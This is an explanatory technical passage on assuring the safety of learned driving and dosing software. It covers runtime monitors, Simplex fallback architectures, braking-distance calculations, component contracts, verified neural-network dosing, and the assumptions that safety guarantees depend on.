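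Finding no violations can also count as evidence if engineers know roughly what share of violations the monitor catches. Let *n* be the number of recorded approaches to stop signs and *c* the share of violations that the monitor catches. If people review its alarms and find no real violation, the rule of three bounds the violation rate at about 3/(*c* × *n*). For a million approaches and a monitor that catches 99% of violations, this is about three in a million. If the monitor catches only half of them because the same signs are hard for both models, the bound rises to six in a million.

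The same overestimate of the monitor only doubles the bound here, whereas it made the joint miss rate 50 times worse when engineers relied on multiplication. A manufacturer could therefore learn a lot from an imperfect monitor and a large fleet. The bound would not cover a kind of violation that the monitor never catches, such as driving past signs completely covered in snow. People would therefore also have to watch a random sample of recordings in which the monitor raised no alarm.

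## Can safety be argued without trusting the learned parts?

For some hazards, safety can be argued without trusting the learned parts. A car can safely use an unverified learned controller if a simple, verified program checks every command and can still brake in time. The safety argument then depends on the simple program, and the learned controller only affects how well the car drives. But the simple program has to detect the hazard by itself. Engineers can write one that detects a solid object in the car's path, but not one that recognises a stop sign.

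### The Simplex architecture

This design is called Simplex. Its inventor, Sha, explains it with sorting in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (2008). Suppose programmers have proved a slow sorting program correct but cannot verify a fast one. A small verified program lets the fast one rearrange the list, but not add, remove or change items, and then checks that the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the final output is correct whatever the fast program does.

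A driving command is harder to check than a sorted list, because nobody can define the correct command for every situation. Simplex instead checks whether the car could still be brought to safety after carrying out the command:

1. The learned controller outputs a command, such as "hold 50 km/h".
2. A monitor predicts the state the car will be in at the next check if it obeys.
3. If a verified fallback controller could still keep the car safe from that state, the car obeys.
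4. Otherwise the fallback takes over and brakes.

If the car starts in a recoverable state, every command that passes the check leads to another recoverable state, so the fallback is never too late. Engineers must also prove that faults in the learned controller cannot corrupt the monitor or the fallback, and that both always run on time.

Aircraft already use this principle. According to Sha, the Boeing 777 has a sophisticated main flight controller and a simpler one based on the Boeing 747's, which had been in use for over 25 years. The main controller should keep the aircraft within the limits the simpler one can handle. Sha also describes a flight guidance system certified only to level C that sends commands to an autopilot certified to level A.

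### When the brakes must take over

Suppose a stationary obstacle is *d* metres ahead of a car travelling at speed *v*, and the fallback slows the car at a constant rate *a*. Let *T* be the reaction time, which is the wait until the next check plus the delay before the brakes take effect.

1. During the reaction time, the car travels *vT*.
2. Braking to a stop takes *v*/*a* seconds at an average speed of *v*/2, so the car travels another *v*²/(2*a*).
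3. The car can safely continue until the next check only if *d* ≥ *vT* + *v*²/(2*a*). Otherwise the monitor must switch now.

With a reaction time of half a second, the switching distances are:

| Speed | Dry road (6 m/s²) | Wet road (3 m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 23 m | 39 m |
| 100 km/h | 78 m | 142 m |
| 130 km/h | 127 m | 235 m |

These figures assume that the car holds its speed until the brakes take effect. If the learned controller could accelerate at 3 m/s² for that half second, the distance for 100 km/h on a dry road would rise from 78 to 86 metres.

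The result also depends heavily on the assumed deceleration. If the monitor assumes a dry road when the road is wet, a car travelling at 100 km/h starts its switch 78 metres from the obstacle and hits it at about 71 km/h, even though the program behaves exactly as engineers proved it would.

### The fallback has to know that an obstacle is there

Checking the inequality is easy, but the monitor needs a value for *d*. If that value comes from a learned detector that has missed the obstacle, the monitor will treat the road as clear and let the car continue.

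*Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) therefore gives the monitor its own obstacle detector, which uses lidar and geometry and has no learned parts. To avoid a collision, the detector needs to find only the distance to the obstacle and a line on the road that the car must not cross. It doesn't need to identify the obstacle. In three of the four fatal crashes the paper reviews, the automated system had failed to detect a vehicle or barrier in its path. In the fourth, the system ignored a pedestrian because its classification of her kept changing, a failure that is impossible for a detector that doesn't classify anything.

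The detector uses an existing algorithm called Depth Clustering. A lidar sends out beams at fixed angles, one above another. The algorithm computes the slope of the line from each measured point to the next one up, and reports an obstacle where the slope changes by more than 10 degrees. If two neighbouring beams hit an upright obstacle on level ground, the algorithm always detects it:

1. The slope between two points on the ground is 0 degrees.
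2. Call the slope from the last ground point to the first point on the obstacle α.
3. The slope between the two points on the obstacle is 90 degrees.
4. The slope therefore changes by α and then by 90 − α. These add up to 90 degrees, so at least one of them is 45 degrees or more.

The guarantee holds only if the beams return to the sensor and one of them hits the ground in front of the obstacle. The obstacle must also be wide enough, about 18 centimetres at 75 metres for one of the sensors. The height needed for guaranteed detection increases with distance, so detection of a low obstacle may be guaranteed only when the car is already close.

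Weather reduces the range. Bansal and colleagues give a rule of thumb that haze cuts it to a tenth and dense fog to a hundredth. We can find the highest safe speed by putting the range *R* into the braking inequality:

*v* = *a*(√(*T*² + 2*R*/*a*) − *T*)

For a roof-mounted lidar with a range of 75 metres in clear air, this gives a safe speed of about 98 km/h on a dry road. In haze, the range falls to 7.5 metres and the safe speed to 25 km/h. In dense fog, the range is 75 centimetres, but the lidar's lowest beam reaches the ground 6.7 metres away, so the guarantee fails at any speed unless the car has other sensors mounted lower down.

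This detector does not help with the stop-sign requirement. A stop sign stands beside the road, so the geometry correctly shows that the car will not hit it. If the learned detector misses the sign, the fallback will not brake for it. To enforce the requirement, the fallback would need another source for the predicate `sign`, such as a surveyed map, but such a map would omit temporary signs.

### Letting the monitor use learned outputs

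Perception Simplex has no information about lanes, so it may make an emergency stop for a vehicle parked in the next lane. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) reduces this problem by letting the monitor use lane boundaries from the learned driving software. The car still brakes for an obstacle in its own lane, but for one in the next lane it only releases the throttle.

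Designers normally keep learned outputs out of a safety monitor because they could mislead it. To decide which ones are acceptable, Bansal and colleagues draw the software as a graph, with an arrow from one function to another wherever a fault can spread. The graph must have no loops, and all its paths must end at a single function, such as the planner. The rules for the monitor are:

- It may use an output if no path of arrows connects that output's function with the learned obstacle detector in either direction. They place lane detection in this category.
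- It may not use the output of an earlier step that the obstacle detector depends on, because a single fault could then mislead both the detector and the monitor.
- It may not use the output of a later step, because that would create a loop, which their analysis does not cover.

Under these rules, a missed obstacle alone cannot cause a collision, as long as the lane boundaries are correct. The guarantee also requires working sensors and brakes, a speed below the safe limit, and obstacles that are stationary or moving away. It therefore does not cover crossing traffic at a junction.

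If lane detection and obstacle detection both fail, there is no guarantee. Let *f*₁ be the probability that the lane fault causes a failure directly, *f*₂ the probability that the missed obstacle causes one if nothing intervenes, and *f*₃ the probability that the lane fault misleads the monitor. The example uses *f*₁ = 0.2, *f*₂ = 0.9 and *f*₃ = 0.5.

| System | Probability of failure if both detectors fail | Example |
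|---|---|---|
| Learned software alone | *f*₁ + *f*₂ − *f*₁*f*₂ | 0.92 |
| Perception Simplex | *f*₁ | 0.20 |
| Synergistic Simplex | *f*₁ + *f*₂*f*₃ − *f*₁*f*₂*f*₃ | 0.56 |

Bansal and colleagues describe the extra risk as marginal, but that is true only if *f*₃ is small or the two detectors rarely fail together. The second condition is doubtful in their experiment, because one driving model, TransFuser++, detects both lanes and obstacles from the same camera and lidar data. Snow on the road could make both outputs wrong even if the graph has no path between them, so the rules for the graph do not exclude the problem of shared failures.

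In Synergistic Simplex, if a command fails the monitor's check, the monitor sends the obstacle's position back to the learned planner and requests a new command. The car brakes only if the new command fails too. This is as safe as braking at once, because every command has to pass the same verified check.

The researchers tested the use of lane boundaries with parked obstacles in the CARLA simulator, in clear daylight. To imitate a missed obstacle, they replayed driving commands recorded on an empty road. They ran each combination ten times:

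| System | Obstacle in the car's lane: runs with a collision | Obstacle near the lane: routes completed |
|---|---|---|
| Learned software alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Synergistic Simplex | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

The measured benefit is therefore far fewer unnecessary stops. In a separate test in the nuPlan simulator, sending obstacle positions to the planner let the car complete 29 of 39 runs with an obstacle in its lane. Ten runs without a collision add little to the safety argument, since they are compatible with a collision rate of up to 26%. The researchers also assumed correct lane boundaries throughout, so they did not test the failure that the new design makes more dangerous.

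### Contracts between components

Simplex protects against one hazard at a time. To argue that a whole system meets a requirement, engineers can give each component a contract, which consists of an assumption about its inputs and surroundings and a guarantee about its behaviour. A component satisfies its contract if the guarantee holds whenever the assumption does. For the stop sign, the contracts might be:

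| Component | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Detector | an unobstructed stop sign is within 40 metres | `sign` is true within 0.1 seconds |
| Controller | `sign` is true | it commands braking within 0.05 seconds |
| Brakes | the controller commands braking | the car is slowing down within 0.05 seconds |

Each component's guarantee satisfies the next component's assumption, so together the contracts imply that the car starts to slow down within 0.2 seconds. If engineers retrain the detector, they need new evidence for its contract but can keep the other two.

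*ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that combines different kinds of evidence for such contracts. A proof in the proof assistant Lean gives a contract a probability of 1. Simulated runs give a lower bound on the probability at a chosen confidence level. Engineers can also enter an assumption, such as a sensor manufacturer's specification, with a probability and a confidence level.

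Suppose two contracts hold with probabilities of at least *p*₁ and *p*₂. In the worst case, their failures never coincide, so both contracts hold with a probability of at least

*p*₁ + *p*₂ − 1.

If the confidence levels are *c*₁ and *c*₂, the confidence in the combined claim is *c*₁ × *c*₂. For example, bounds of 99% and 95.6%, each with 99.9% confidence, give 94.6% with 99.8% confidence. The pieces of evidence must be independent, for instance because they come from separate simulations, but the components don't have to fail independently, which is a major advantage over multiplying miss rates.

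In the tool's first case study, an emergency braking system measures the distance to the car in front with a radar, a laser and a camera, and uses the median of the three values. Vin and colleagues assume that the radar is accurate if the car in front is wide enough and that the laser is accurate if there is no rain or snow. The median of three numbers lies between any two of them, so if the radar and the laser are both accurate, the median is too, whatever the camera measures.

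This argument covered 35% of the situations in the study, so the tool could spend all its simulation time on the other 65%. After eight hours, it established with 99.8% confidence that the car has at least a 94.59% probability of keeping its distance. Testing the system as a whole for the same time gave a bound of 91.55%, which the combined method exceeded within 15 minutes.

In the second case study, a drone flies along a wall in the wind. 53% of the situations needed no simulation. Eight hours gave a bound of 99.81%, compared with 99.61% for testing the drone as a whole. Getting these bounds from tests alone would take about 3,600 and 1,800 situations without a failure, respectively, so the benefit was similar to doubling the number of tests.

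A bound of 94.59% still allows the braking system to fail in about one situation in 18. The bound could not have exceeded 99%, because Vin and colleagues assumed a 99% probability that the brakes slow the car as required. The study also contained no trained network. The researchers simulated the three sensors, including the camera, by adding errors to the true distance. They leave the gap between simulation and real driving to later work.

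### Models propose and checkers decide

Vin and colleagues wrote the Lean proofs for the braking system by hand, which took a long time. The AI coding tool Claude Code wrote the proofs for the drone in a few minutes. Lean checks the proofs, so using an AI tool to write them does not weaken the result.

Zheng and colleagues want to apply this division of labour much more widely. In October 2026 they proposed the Foundation Model Assurance Stack, in which foundation models draft specifications, tests, contracts and monitors, and independent tools accept or reject the drafts. A monitor for the stop-sign requirement could be developed like this:

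1. Engineers approve a formula that requires the car to decelerate within 0.2 seconds whenever `sign` is true.
2. A language model writes a monitoring program for it.
3. A checker searches for a trace on which the program and the formula give different verdicts.
4. If it finds one, the model uses that trace to revise the program, and the checker tries again.
5. If the checker proves that no such trace exists, engineers can install the program.

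The trusted base then includes the formula and the checker, but not the language model. In operation, the accepted monitor becomes part of a Simplex system with a verified fallback.

The method needs a checker for each kind of draft. No program can fully check the translation from English to a formula, so Zheng and colleagues rely on consistency checks, tests and human review for that step. Monitors may also need thresholds that engineers can set only by testing, and Zheng and colleagues state that such thresholds are not formal guarantees.

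The Stack is a research agenda that grew out of a seminar, and nobody has evaluated it as a complete system. Zheng and colleagues point out a weakness that better checkers would not remove. If the software's description of the scene omits a pedestrian, the reasoning based on it can be formally correct but wrong about the real scene. They suggest recording how the software obtained each fact in the description and how uncertain that fact is. This would help when the perception software assigns high uncertainty to its output, but not when it wrongly describes the road as empty with high confidence.

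### A case in which the chain closes

*Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026) goes from a requirement to a proof about a system that contains a neural network. The network chooses doses of vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys if its concentration in the blood gets too high. Every 12 hours, the network receives the patient's drug concentration, temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight, and outputs a dose. The requirement is that the concentration never exceeds a limit, *C*_safe.

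The researchers use a standard simplified model, which treats the body as a single container that absorbs and eliminates the drug at known rates. In this model, the concentration from one dose rises to a peak and then falls, and the height of the peak is proportional to the dose. The proof works as follows:

1. Let *c* be the concentration when the network chooses a dose *f*(*c*), with the patient's other measurements fixed. Let *K* be the peak concentration that one unit of the drug adds.
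2. The dose is safe if *c* + *K* × *f*(*c*) ≤ *C*_safe.
3. The verifier Marabou proves this inequality for every permitted input, such as all ages from 18 to 89 and all weights from 50 to 100 kilograms.
4. The proof assistant Rocq extends the result to any number of doses by induction. Each earlier dose has passed its peak by the time of the next one, so its contribution can only fall. The total concentration therefore stays below the current level plus the new peak, which step 3 has already bounded.

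Suppose *K* is 0.0155 mg/L per milligram and the limit is 20 mg/L. A dose of 1,000 milligrams adds at most 15.5 mg/L, so the network may choose it only if the concentration is 4.5 mg/L or lower.

Several features make this possible. The requirement concerns a number that the network receives as an input, so grounding is not a problem. Known equations describe how a dose changes that number. The condition on each dose is linear in the network's output, which suits the verifier, and the network is small, with 192 hidden neurons. Emergency braking has similar features once the distance to the obstacle is known, but the stop-sign requirement does not concern a number that the network receives as an input.

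Even here, the result depends on things outside the proof. Rocq accepts Marabou's answer as an axiom, so a bug in Marabou could invalidate the theorem. The model simplifies the body to a single container and describes a drug taken by mouth, whereas hospitals treat serious infections with vancomycin through a drip because the gut absorbs very little of it. As printed, the theorem counts only the network's doses and omits any drug already in the blood at the start. The same induction should work with that drug included, as long as its concentration is already falling.

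The proof also does not show whether the treatment works, because a network that always chose a dose too small to help would still satisfy the safety requirement. Sirman and colleagues trained the network on simulated patients and did not evaluate its dosing.

### What guarantees take for granted

Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, describe the general pattern behind such results. Researchers prove that a model of a system has some property. The real system has the property too if certain assumptions connect it to the model. To find out what those assumptions are, Li and colleagues read 104 papers on cyber-physical systems from 2014 to 2024 and extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees. They labelled each assumption by subject, sometimes with more than one label:

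| Subject of the assumption | Share of labels |
|---|---|
| The mathematical model, including any neural network | 53.8% |
| Outside conditions, such as other road users, faults and supporting tools | 19.0% |
| The physical system, including its starting state and timing | 18.7% |
| Sensing and perception | 8.5% |

Papers rarely stated specific properties of the neural networks they used or assumptions about sensing and perception, even when their safety guarantees depended on those assumptions. The small shares do not prove that researchers overlooked these subjects. Li and colleagues assigned the labels by hand and acknowledge that their broad label for abstract models may have included some assumptions about perception. Their selection of papers probably also under-represents research on perception.

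Many safety guarantees held only for certain starting states. For example, if someone switches on the braking monitor when the car is 10 metres from a wall and travelling at 100 km/h, no fallback can prevent a crash.

Li and colleagues recommend that researchers state what their guarantees require of the sensors and show how the guarantees change if the sensors perform worse. They cite a control method whose proof holds as long as no more than a fixed number of measurements are missing in any window of a given length. A similar assumption for the stop sign might be that the detector misses a visible sign in at most two of any ten consecutive images. Engineers could test this on labelled recordings, but the car could not check it on the road.
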